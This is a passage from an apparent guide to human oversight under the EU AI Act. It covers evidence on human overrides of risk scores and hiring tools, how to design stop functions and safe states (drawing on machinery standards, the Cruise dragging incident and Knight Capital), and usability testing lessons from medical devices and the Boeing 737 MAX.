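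A technical fault later turned out to have distorted some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this to study what staff do when a score is wrong, comparing recalculated scores with those that staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, so they overrode the label in about a third of them despite the extra step. They investigated 57% of the cases that were labelled mandatory only because of the fault.

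Staff were better at spotting risks that the tool had understated. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have had good reasons, since more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

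De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, which had the correct version of the information the tool had miscalculated. Staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. The study couldn't test either explanation, and a recalculated score is still only an estimate of the danger to a child. But the contrast with Poland suggests that a vendor should pay as much attention to the evidence behind an override as to the number of clicks it takes. A recruiter who can open the original CV can use it to challenge the tool's output, but if she sees only the data the tool extracted, she will probably repeat its mistake.

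It also matters which overrides need approval. Allegheny required approval only for leaving a high-scoring case uninvestigated, where a mistake could leave a child in danger. In hiring, a wrong rejection usually does more harm than an unnecessary interview. A vendor that wants an approval step could therefore require it for overrides that turn an invitation into a rejection, and let recruiters reverse a rejection without it.

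### Judges who depart from risk scores

In the United States, the possibility of an override has helped justify using algorithms at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two cases in which the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept discretion over how to use them.

Judges do use that discretion. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates whether an arrested person will miss court or commit another crime. The judges had to choose between release on a signature and cash bail (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges who saw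 the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without the tool.

The analysis of the trial also found that the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. The judges therefore probably improved on the tool's recommendations in some of the 30% of cases in which they departed from them.

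*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges in a large city on or near the US east coast did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The study compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, since a strict judge will see fewer released people reoffend simply by releasing fewer. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

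The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people and the explanation for their success is tentative.

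Angelova and colleagues also cite a study closer to our example, in which Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who overrode recommendations often ended up with worse employees. Research on medical guidelines is more mixed. Abaluck and colleagues found that differences in how patients respond to treatment didn't justify most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

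Overrides can also affect some groups more than others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial disparities in pretrial release. In Virginia, judges with the same discretion sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, but they also spared young people the longer sentences that the tool would have produced. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment there. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a study cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overriding them.

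### The Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment

The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested overrides in hiring and lending with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were real people who had earlier completed two tasks. For the hiring decisions, they had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending decisions, they had received money and chosen how much to pay back. Each professional then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured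 men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but relied little on either. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice.

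This frequent disagreement didn't protect applicants from discrimination. Participants without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, but turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. People's own preferences still influenced their choices in all three groups, so some overrides of the fair AI brought back the bias its designers had tried to remove.

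The experiment gave participants little chance to make a good override, though. They saw six facts about each applicant, such as age, education and an interview score, and the AI used some or all of the same facts. A recruiter with a full application may find a licence that the tool missed, but participants could not find anything of that kind. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often recruiters would follow a real hiring tool. The experiment is more relevant for showing that people can disagree with an AI often and still absorb its bias.

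In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own summary, recommends giving people this guidance, as well as data on their performance and possible biases.

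For our tool, useful guidance would list facts that justify an override, such as a qualification the tool missed or a diploma it often scores wrongly. It would also list poor reasons, such as a foreign-sounding name or one bad experience with a previous employee. Telling recruiters to "use your judgement" would leave them like the weaker bail judges, who had extra information but used it badly.

### What an override rate can show

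A manager who wants to know whether oversight works may start by counting overrides, since the software records them. Suppose a hiring tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 1,000 applicants, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. A recruiter overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the 900 right ones. She corrects 60 errors and introduces 45 new ones, which leaves 85 wrong decisions instead of 100.

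If she overrides 7% of the right recommendations instead of 5%, she turns 63 of them into wrong decisions. The total number of wrong decisions rises to 103, so the applicants as a group would have been better off if she had approved everything. Yet her override rate rises only from 10.5% to 12.3%.

More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs she overrides and f the share of right ones. Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if

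e × h > (1 − e) × f

With 10% of outputs wrong and h at 60%, f has to stay below about 6.7%. This limit falls as the tool gets more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the recruiter's original habits would correct 12 decisions and spoil 49, and she would have to keep f below about 1.2% to correct more than she spoiled. An update that makes the tool more accurate can therefore cause her overrides to do more harm than good, even though she works exactly as before.

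This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If rejecting a good applicant does more harm than interviewing an unsuitable one, a recruiter who reverses wrong rejections but also interviews some unsuitable applicants may be doing well, even if she increases the total number of errors.

The same number of overrides can also produce very different results. Here are three recruiters who each override 105 of the 1,000 recommendations:

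| Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 10 | 95 | 185 |

The last recruiter does about as well as someone who picks 105 recommendations at random, but all three would look the same in a report on override rates.

A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. At the Polish rate of 0.58%, our recruiter would override about six recommendations in 1,000. She might have caught every error if only six were wrong, but if 100 were wrong, she would have missed at least 94, perhaps because the form took too long or because she had stopped checking. Bauer argues that people lose the ability to override precisely when the system is good, and that the output doesn't show this loss, so years of correct results don't prove that anyone could still step in.

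Neither a high nor a low override rate therefore shows good oversight. A chain that set its recruiters a 10% override target could get the results in any row of the table.

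## What does it take to stop a system in a safe state?

An override corrects only one decision, so it doesn't help much if the tool makes a new mistake every few seconds. If the ranking tool starts rejecting everyone with a forklift licence, the recruiter has to stop the tool. Article 14(4)(e) requires that she be able to stop it and that it then halt in a safe state.

The Act doesn't define "safe state", but a workable definition is a condition in which the halted system causes no unacceptable harm. Switching a system off can produce that condition or make things worse, so a provider has to find out what stopping the system does before designing the stop button.

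### Why cutting the power may not be enough

Some grinding machines hold metal in place with an electromagnet. If an emergency stop cut all the power, the magnet could release the metal while the grinding wheel was still turning, and the metal could fly across the workshop. ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops for machinery, lists magnetic holders and brakes as equipment that may have to keep running after a stop.

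Machine builders therefore distinguish three categories of stop, defined in another standard, IEC 60204-1. The table takes its descriptions of machines from *Stop Categories*, a page in Universal Robots' manual, and applies the same idea to our tool while it is sending 400 rejections.

| Category | What a machine does | What the ranking tool would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Shuts down in the middle of message 187, and nobody knows whether it went out |
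| 1 | Stops in a controlled way, then loses power | Finishes message 187, records that it went out and shuts down |
| 2 | Stops in a controlled way and keeps its power | Pauses after message 187 and keeps the queue on the screen |

According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. Category 0 suits a machine that stops quickly by itself. Category 1 is better for a heavy drum that would spin for a minute without power but can stop in five seconds if its motor brakes it. Category 2 is not suitable for an emergency shutdown, as wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* explains. It leaves the motor powered, so a fault or a stray command could set it moving again.

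Software has a similar weakness, because a paused program can resume after an error or an automatic restart. But shutting the tool down would hide the queue just when the recruiter needs to see it. The vendor can solve this by leaving the tool on and withdrawing its permission to send. The email system would then reject the tool's messages even if the tool resumed.

ISO 13850 doesn't apply to hiring software, but a vendor could borrow several of its requirements:

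- One human action is enough to trigger the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function, without impairing protective ones such as the release of trapped people.
- The machine stops without creating new hazards and without anyone having to do anything else.
- The person deciding whether to press the button doesn't have to consider what will happen as a result.

The rule about consequences shifts work from the operator to the designer. If our recruiter has to wonder whether the stop will delete 213 unsent messages, she will hesitate or phone the IT department first. The vendor has to make the stop harmless enough that she can use it when she only suspects a problem.

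ISO also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other safeguards. Similarly, under Article 14(2), human oversight can't replace accuracy and testing.

### Systems that have to keep working

Suppose an AI component that adjusts how much air a ventilator gives a patient starts to behave oddly. A nurse must be able to stop the component without cutting off the patient's air. The safe state could be a fixed setting that a doctor chose beforehand, with an alarm and a hand-operated bag beside the bed in case the whole machine fails.

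Point (e) seems to allow this, because it covers the ability to intervene in the system's operation "or" to interrupt the system. The ventilator's provider could argue that switching to the fixed setting is an intervention. A hiring vendor could hardly use that argument to leave out a stop control, since its tool can halt without endangering anyone's life.

A self-driving car can't simply switch off on a motorway. Automated-driving rules use the term "minimal-risk manoeuvre" for what a vehicle does by itself to reach a stable stop when it can't safely carry on. It may have to do this because a part has failed or the driver hasn't responded to a request to take over. Some risk remains, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard.

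Which manoeuvre is possible depends on what still works. Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors and ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, sorted faults into five levels, listed in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|
| A harmless fault | Carries on until the end of its shift |
| A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
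| A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers away from high-risk areas such as junctions |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

As the car loses more functions, the safe states it can still reach get worse, so a provider can decide in advance which state the system should fall back to after each kind of fault. But the table covers only the car's condition, and the right manoeuvre also depends on the car's surroundings.

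### A safe manoeuvre that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting her and that a human driver probably couldn't have either.

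The car braked to a stop about 1.8 seconds after hitting her. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

How Cruise's software responded depended partly on where on the car the collision had occurred. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to determine this detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore selected a pullover in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software reject the place where it had stopped.

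The dragging ended because a check unrelated to detecting people stopped the car. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the car's self-monitoring treated this as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later. A simple check like this can be worth having alongside more sophisticated software because it relies on different information, but here it came too late to prevent the dragging.

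Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the company's cars pull over after many collisions but should sometimes stay where they are. A car could wrongly pull over again if it hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems and changed it so that the car would have remained stationary in the October collision. Two of Cruise's crash reports had left out what happened after the impact, which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later addressed in a consent order.

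Exponent pointed out that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. A provider could program the car to stay put after any contact that its sensors can't explain, but that would be dangerous on a railway crossing. The provider needs to test its safe manoeuvres in cases where the system has misunderstood the situation, because a collision can disrupt the information that those manoeuvres depend on.

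### What is a safe state for software that only decides?

A ranking tool is not necessarily safe when it is off, because people are waiting for its decisions and some of the decisions it has already made may be wrong. A vendor might overlook this, since the tool can't physically injure anyone.

The stop should hold back every decision the tool has made but not yet sent, as well as the unprocessed applications. If the tool has been misreading forklift licences since the morning, the 213 rejections still in the queue may contain the same mistake as the 187 already sent. The recruiter should check the queued rejections before she releases any.

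Decisions that have already gone out need tracing, because a fault usually starts before anyone notices it. If an update introduced the mistake on Monday and the recruiter stops the tool on Wednesday, stopping it doesn't help the people rejected in between. The record the vendor keeps for reversing single outputs can also be used to list everything the tool has sent since the update.

The chain also needs a manual process ready. Suppose the recruiter stops the tool at noon on Monday with 600 applications unread, and interviews start on Friday. Reading the applications at three minutes each takes 30 hours, but she has only 28 hours until Thursday evening, even if she spends every eight-hour day on nothing else. The chain should decide beforehand who will help her or whether the interviews can wait. The vendor can help by providing a list of the applications, without scores, that still opens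 when the tool is stopped.

For some systems, holding cases in a queue until the system is repaired would itself be harmful. Annex III covers AI that prioritises emergency calls, for example, and those callers can't wait. The safe state there would be to send every call straight to a human dispatcher. If a system that assesses welfare benefits stops the day before payments are due, the safest course may be to pay everyone the same as last month and correct any errors later.

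### The kill function in algorithmic trading

EU financial law already requires a stop function for software that acts by sending messages. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) covers investment firms whose algorithms place orders on financial markets. Under Article 12, *Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, an effective kill function is essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

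Stopping the system can't undo a trade that has gone through or unsend an email, so it limits the damage only if someone does it quickly.

When the order system of the US broker Knight Capital malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, the firm had no procedure for stopping it. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

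Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. Because of a change made in 2005, the old function no longer detected when it had completed a customer's order, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

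The SEC found that an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of trades building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no automatic alarm and wasn't connected to anything that could block orders.

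Technicians then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and our recruiter needs the same. The vendor could suggest a rule such as "If the tool rejects more than 90% of a batch, stop it first and investigate afterwards", and the chain could adjust the figure for vacancies that attract many unsuitable applicants. Managers should also tell her that they won't blame her for a stop that proves unnecessary.

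### How much time does the overseer have?

Knight's staff had 45 minutes, but an overseer of a fast machine may have only seconds. In the example below, which uses invented times, harm follows 20 seconds after a fault.

| Step | Watching one system | Watching several |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the fault and sounds an alarm | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| The overseer notices the alarm | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
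| She decides what to do | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| She presses the button | 1 second | 1 second |
| The system settles into a safe state | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Total | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

With the same alarm and the same stop button, an overseer watching one system has a second to spare, while an overseer watching several is three seconds too late. A deployer could therefore make a good stop function useless by giving its overseer more systems to watch, so the provider should state the maximum number of systems per overseer in the instructions for use.

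The design can also shorten the decision, which takes as long as six seconds because the overseer has to work out whether the alarm is real and what the stop will do. If a written rule and a harmless stop reduced this to two seconds, the overseer with several systems would also need 19 seconds in total.

A one-second margin is still too small if the figures are averages, since people will often be slower than average. The provider should plan with response times that nearly everyone can achieve, and measure them when people aren't expecting an alarm. The analysis published by Cruise cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to hazards they expected, while drivers took about two to three seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night. Drivers are normally watching the road, so an overseer who has to turn to another screen may well need longer.

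By these figures, nobody could have kept the Cruise car stationary after its first stop, which lasted less than a tenth of a second. Someone with a remote stop control would have had about seven seconds to shorten the dragging. According to Cruise's interview notes, one remote assistant saw and heard the bumps and another saw the car already pulling over, but the law firm that investigated for Cruise could not interview either assistant.

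### When nobody can react in time

The draft European standard has a heading on systems where live human intervention is technically infeasible. People can still control such a system by setting limits before it starts, which it must then enforce automatically.

Knight had a limit on the account but no automatic control to enforce it. If the limit had been able to block orders, it could have cut the losses even if no one had noticed the problem. The European Commission also requires firms that give clients direct electronic access to markets to have systems that can automatically block or cancel certain orders.

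Suppose our tool rejects applicants as soon as they apply. The vendor could let it send at most 20 rejections an hour and hold the rest for the recruiter. If an update made every decision wrong, no more than 20 people would receive a wrongful rejection in the first hour. A tool that wrongly rejected two people an hour could stay under the limit for months, so the chain would still need to review samples.

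An automatic limit probably doesn't fulfil point (e) by itself, because Article 14(4) is about what people can do. The provider should add a manual stop, which also helps when a fault continues after the first few seconds. If neither the limits nor the manual stop can keep the harm acceptable, the provider should slow the system down or not sell it for that use.

### Stopping one part and starting again

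Stopping the whole system can be excessive. If the tool misreads applications for one warehouse job, the chain may want to keep hiring cashiers. ISO 13850 normally requires an emergency stop to cover the whole machine, but allows separate stops for sections if halting all linked machinery would add hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Workers must be able to tell which section each button stops.

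Trading software offers finer control. CQG's *Emergency Controls* let a firm cancel orders by trader, account or algorithm, among other criteria. Our vendor could offer separate controls for a single vacancy, for rejections only, and for the whole tool. But a partial stop works only if the recruiter knows where the fault is. Knight's technicians didn't know, and their attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers. A recruiter who is unsure should stop the whole tool and release the unaffected parts later.

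She also needs help if the tool's screen freezes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* provides for a second kill function, operated by the trading venue, which can cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so. The chain's IT department could similarly block the tool's outgoing emails from outside the tool.

Restarting should require a separate decision. Under ISO 13850, a stop remains in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. If our tool resumed as soon as the recruiter released the stop, it could send the 213 held rejections with the mistake still in them. Before restarting it, the vendor should run test applications with known answers and rescore the applications whose rejections were held. The tool also has to skip the 187 people who have already received a message, unless the recruiter is sending them a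 correction.

The chain could then restart with a small batch that the recruiter checks in full. Cruise similarly planned to install the corrected software in its supervised test cars before putting any driverless car back on the road.

### Mistaken and malicious stops

A stop that is easy to use is also easy to trigger by accident. On a machine, a raised collar around the button or a better position for it can prevent this. CQG asks users to confirm before it cancels their orders, but confirmation takes up the overseer's time and conflicts with ISO's rule that one action must be enough to trigger the stop.

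The harder a mistake is to undo, the more protection a control needs. Pausing our tool should take one click, because an accidental pause wastes only a few minutes. Permanently cancelling 400 messages should require confirmation. The recruiter has time to read the confirmation question because the pause has already stopped the tool.

Somebody could also stop a system to cause harm. A resentful employee might freeze the chain's hiring just before Christmas, or an attacker might halt a fleet of driverless cars in front of a hospital. Requiring two people to approve every stop would make this harder, but it would also delay stops in real emergencies. For the ranking tool, the vendor could let each recruiter stop it alone under her own login. The tool would record who stopped it and notify a second person at once. That person needs the authority to check and restart the tool, even at weekends,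 or a malicious stop could last until Monday. A remote stop command for a vehicle needs stronger protection, and the car has to verify who sent the command before stopping.

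## What can be taken from usability engineering and human-factors standards?

A working stop control is useless if the recruiter doesn't recognise when to press it. Makers of infusion pumps and aircraft cockpits know this problem because their regulators want evidence about users as well as the product. These fields have a method for finding out whether an overseer has the abilities that Article 14 lists.

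The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers submit evidence from tests with users if a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains in detail how to run such tests.

FDA's definition of a use error also helps with oversight. It covers something a user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected, could cause harm, and isn't solely the result of a device failure. Suppose the ranking tool misreads a CV and the recruiter accepts the resulting score. The vendor might treat this as a software bug and repair only the file converter. Under this definition, accepting the score can also be a use error, so the vendor should ask why the screen didn't help the recruiter notice the fault.

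### The medical-device process, applied to a misread CV

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, outlines a process that runs from describing the users to a final test with them. Our vendor could follow the same steps.

The vendor would start by describing the users and their surroundings. The overseer is a recruiter without technical training who has 200 applications waiting, answers the phone between them, and sees the scores through the chain's personnel system. The vendor will learn more about these conditions by watching recruiters at work than by asking the purchasing department.

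The vendor would then look for features of the screen that invite mistakes, and for problems already known from earlier versions or similar products. From these it would write hazard-related use scenarios, which describe step by step how using the product could lead to harm. One might read:

1. A forklift driver uploads a two-page CV, and the file converter drops the second page, which lists his licence.
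2. The tool finds no licence and gives him 31 points.
3. The ranking shows the score without any sign that a page is missing.
4. The recruiter doesn't open the original CV.
5. She approves the rejection.

The vendor also has to choose scenarios for the final test. FDA advises manufacturers to choose them by the severity of the possible harm, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and many use errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. Our vendor probably doesn't know how often recruiters skip the original CV, but it knows that a qualified person could miss out on a job when they do.

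Next, the vendor designs the interface. FDA's order of preference is the same as in machine safety:

- Safe design: the tool compares the number of pages it received with the number it read, and withholds the score if they differ.
- Protective measures: the "reject" button stays locked until the recruiter has opened the original CV.
- Information: the manual warns that the tool sometimes misses pages.

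While the design is still changing, the vendor runs small "formative" tests. Suppose five recruiters try a prototype that displays "1 of 2 pages read", and two think the applicant forgot to upload a page. The vendor can change the message to "Our software failed to read page 2" and test it again the following week.

The final, or "summative", evaluation has stricter conditions. FDA wants participants who represent the real users, the finished interface and realistic surroundings. The manufacturer's own employees should almost never take part. Participants should receive the same training as customers and then wait before the test, at least an hour in some cases and a day or more in others, so that it doesn't measure recall of what they have just been taught. They also shouldn't think aloud, because people don't do that in ordinary use.

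Our vendor could give working recruiters 40 applications, including the misread CV, without telling the recruiters what it is testing. It should decide beforehand what counts as success, such as opening the original CV before rejecting the driver. Afterwards, it should interview every participant who made a mistake. Some won't have noticed their mistake, which is why the FDA doesn't accept participants' opinions as a substitute for observing them.

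FDA uses a hypothetical infusion device to show the value of interviewing test participants. At one screen, three participants start to flush the line before disconnecting it from the patient. Two others make no mistake but say in interviews that the screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error.

If several recruiters reject the driver, the vendor can't just promise a clearer manual or more training. The FDA accepts these remedies only with new test data showing that they work. This rule would be worth copying for automation bias, because a printed warning is the easiest response to a bad test result.

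### How much can 15 people reveal?

FDA recommends at least 15 participants for each distinct group of users. If recruiters and store managers both oversee the ranking tool but use it differently, the vendor needs 30. According to Outsourced Pharma (2019), IEC's companion guidance suggests that five to eight people can find many of the problems in the formative tests.

Such small numbers can work because one failure is enough to reveal a problem. If a problem affects a share p of users, one user avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all n participants avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is therefore

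1 − (1 − p)^n

| Users the problem affects | Chance with 5 participants | Chance with 15 | Chance with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 76% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| One in a hundred | 5% | 14% | 26% |

A test with 15 people will therefore probably reveal a common problem but miss a rare one. The vendor would need 299 participants for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in a hundred.

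The figure of 15 also has some experimental support. FDA cites a study in which Faulkner (2003) tested software with 60 people and then drew 100 smaller samples from them. Samples of five revealed 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst revealed only 55%. Samples of 15 revealed 97% on average and never less than 90%. Increasing the sample size from 15 to 30 added less than two percentage points on average.

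But Faulkner studied one piece of software, and the FDA warns that the assumptions behind such formulas don't hold in practice, mainly because people vary so much in how likely they are to encounter a problem. If all 15 of our recruiters come from a head office where everybody knows warehouse work, they may all wonder why an experienced driver has no licence, while a recruiter who normally hires cashiers might not.

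The formula also assumes that every participant encounters the situation. If the tool misreads one CV in a hundred and the vendor tests it on 40 ordinary applications per person, only about a third of the participants will see a misread CV. The vendor therefore has to plant one in each participant's set.

Even if no participant makes a mistake, the test provides little information about how common that mistake is. If none of the 15 recruiters rejects the driver, the true share who would reject him could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. FDA accepts this limit because its test is meant to find design flaws and their causes, not to measure error rates. According to slides published by the National Academies, statistically powered studies like those in clinical trials would need hundreds or thousands of participants.

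This limits what the method can do about automation bias. Researchers already know that people follow wrong advice, so the vendor learns little from finding one recruiter who does. The vendor needs to know how often overseers miss errors and whether a new screen makes this rarer, which takes a different kind of test. The 15-person test is better suited to concrete faults, such as an override that nobody can find or a message that people misunderstand.

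### What aviation requires of cockpit equipment

Aircraft makers have a legal duty that resembles Article 14. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, regulates equipment that pilots use from their seats under CS 25.1302, which appears in its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The American version, in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the manufacturer to show, for each system "individually and in combination" with the others, that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks it is intended for.

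Our vendor could learn from the duty to test systems in combination. A recruiter uses the ranking tool with an email program, a calendar and the personnel system. A reject button that works well in the vendor's window may cause mistakes if the personnel system has a button of the same colour that does something else.

EASA's guidance on the rule covers controls, displays, system behaviour, system integration and error management. Error management means designing equipment to help trained people notice and recover from the mistakes they will still make. FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), the matching US guidance, also has a chapter on planning certification and communicating with the authority. FDA similarly encourages manufacturers to submit a draft test plan before testing, so that they don't find out afterwards that they tested the wrong thing.

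EASA is now extending this work to AI. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and EASA presents it as a response to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14. As with machinery, those requirements can apply to aircraft only through the sector's own law.

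Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal distinguishes between AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with one (Level 2). It is meant to prepare the industry for future requirements on both, and includes guidance on human factors, AI assurance and ethics. A ranking tool that only recommends would probably be closest to Level 1. If it also sent rejections and booked interviews, the recruiter would need to know at all times which of these tasks the tool was doing and which were hers.

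The framework is still developing. The consultation ran for three months, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for specific areas of aviation. EASA also took comments until 12 August 2026 on a new issue of its Concept Paper on AI.

### When a safety assessment assumes the human response

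Aviation also shows the danger of relying on human-factors assumptions that nobody has tested realistically. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed the safety of the aircraft's MCAS software. Its findings were based on preliminary information because Indonesia and Ethiopia were still investigating the crashes.

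MCAS lowered the nose automatically when either of two sensors indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On both flights, a sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds later.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a fault, react immediately and follow a procedure they had memorised. It tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, as the software would have. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the fault, so the test pilots didn't experience the reading's other effects. These included alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes, and a control column that vibrates to warn of a stall.

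The crews on the real flights faced all of these at once. The Lion Air crew countered the software more than 20 times in six minutes without stopping it. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had encountered the same fault, switched off the automatic adjustment after several interventions and landed safely. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

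Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the safety requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training, so Boeing's optimistic assumption about pilots led to weaker requirements for the system.

A hiring vendor could make the same mistake in its risk assessment by rating a misread CV as low-risk because "the recruiter will check the original". Nobody would then have to improve the file converter. If the vendor tests whether recruiters catch the error, it should reproduce the whole fault instead of just planting a low score. A converter that drops pages may do so for 60 applicants at once, triggering a drift alert, a dozen low-confidence labels and a phone call from a store manager. A recruiter who catches one bad score in a quiet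 room may miss it while dealing with all of these.

The 737 MAX also had a stop control. Two switches cut off MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric adjustment of the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used them, yet the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. A test of a stop control therefore has to continue until people have reached a safe state, not just until they have found the control.

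The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and cockpit systems to show pilots which action to take first. It also wanted validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

### One set of files for two laws

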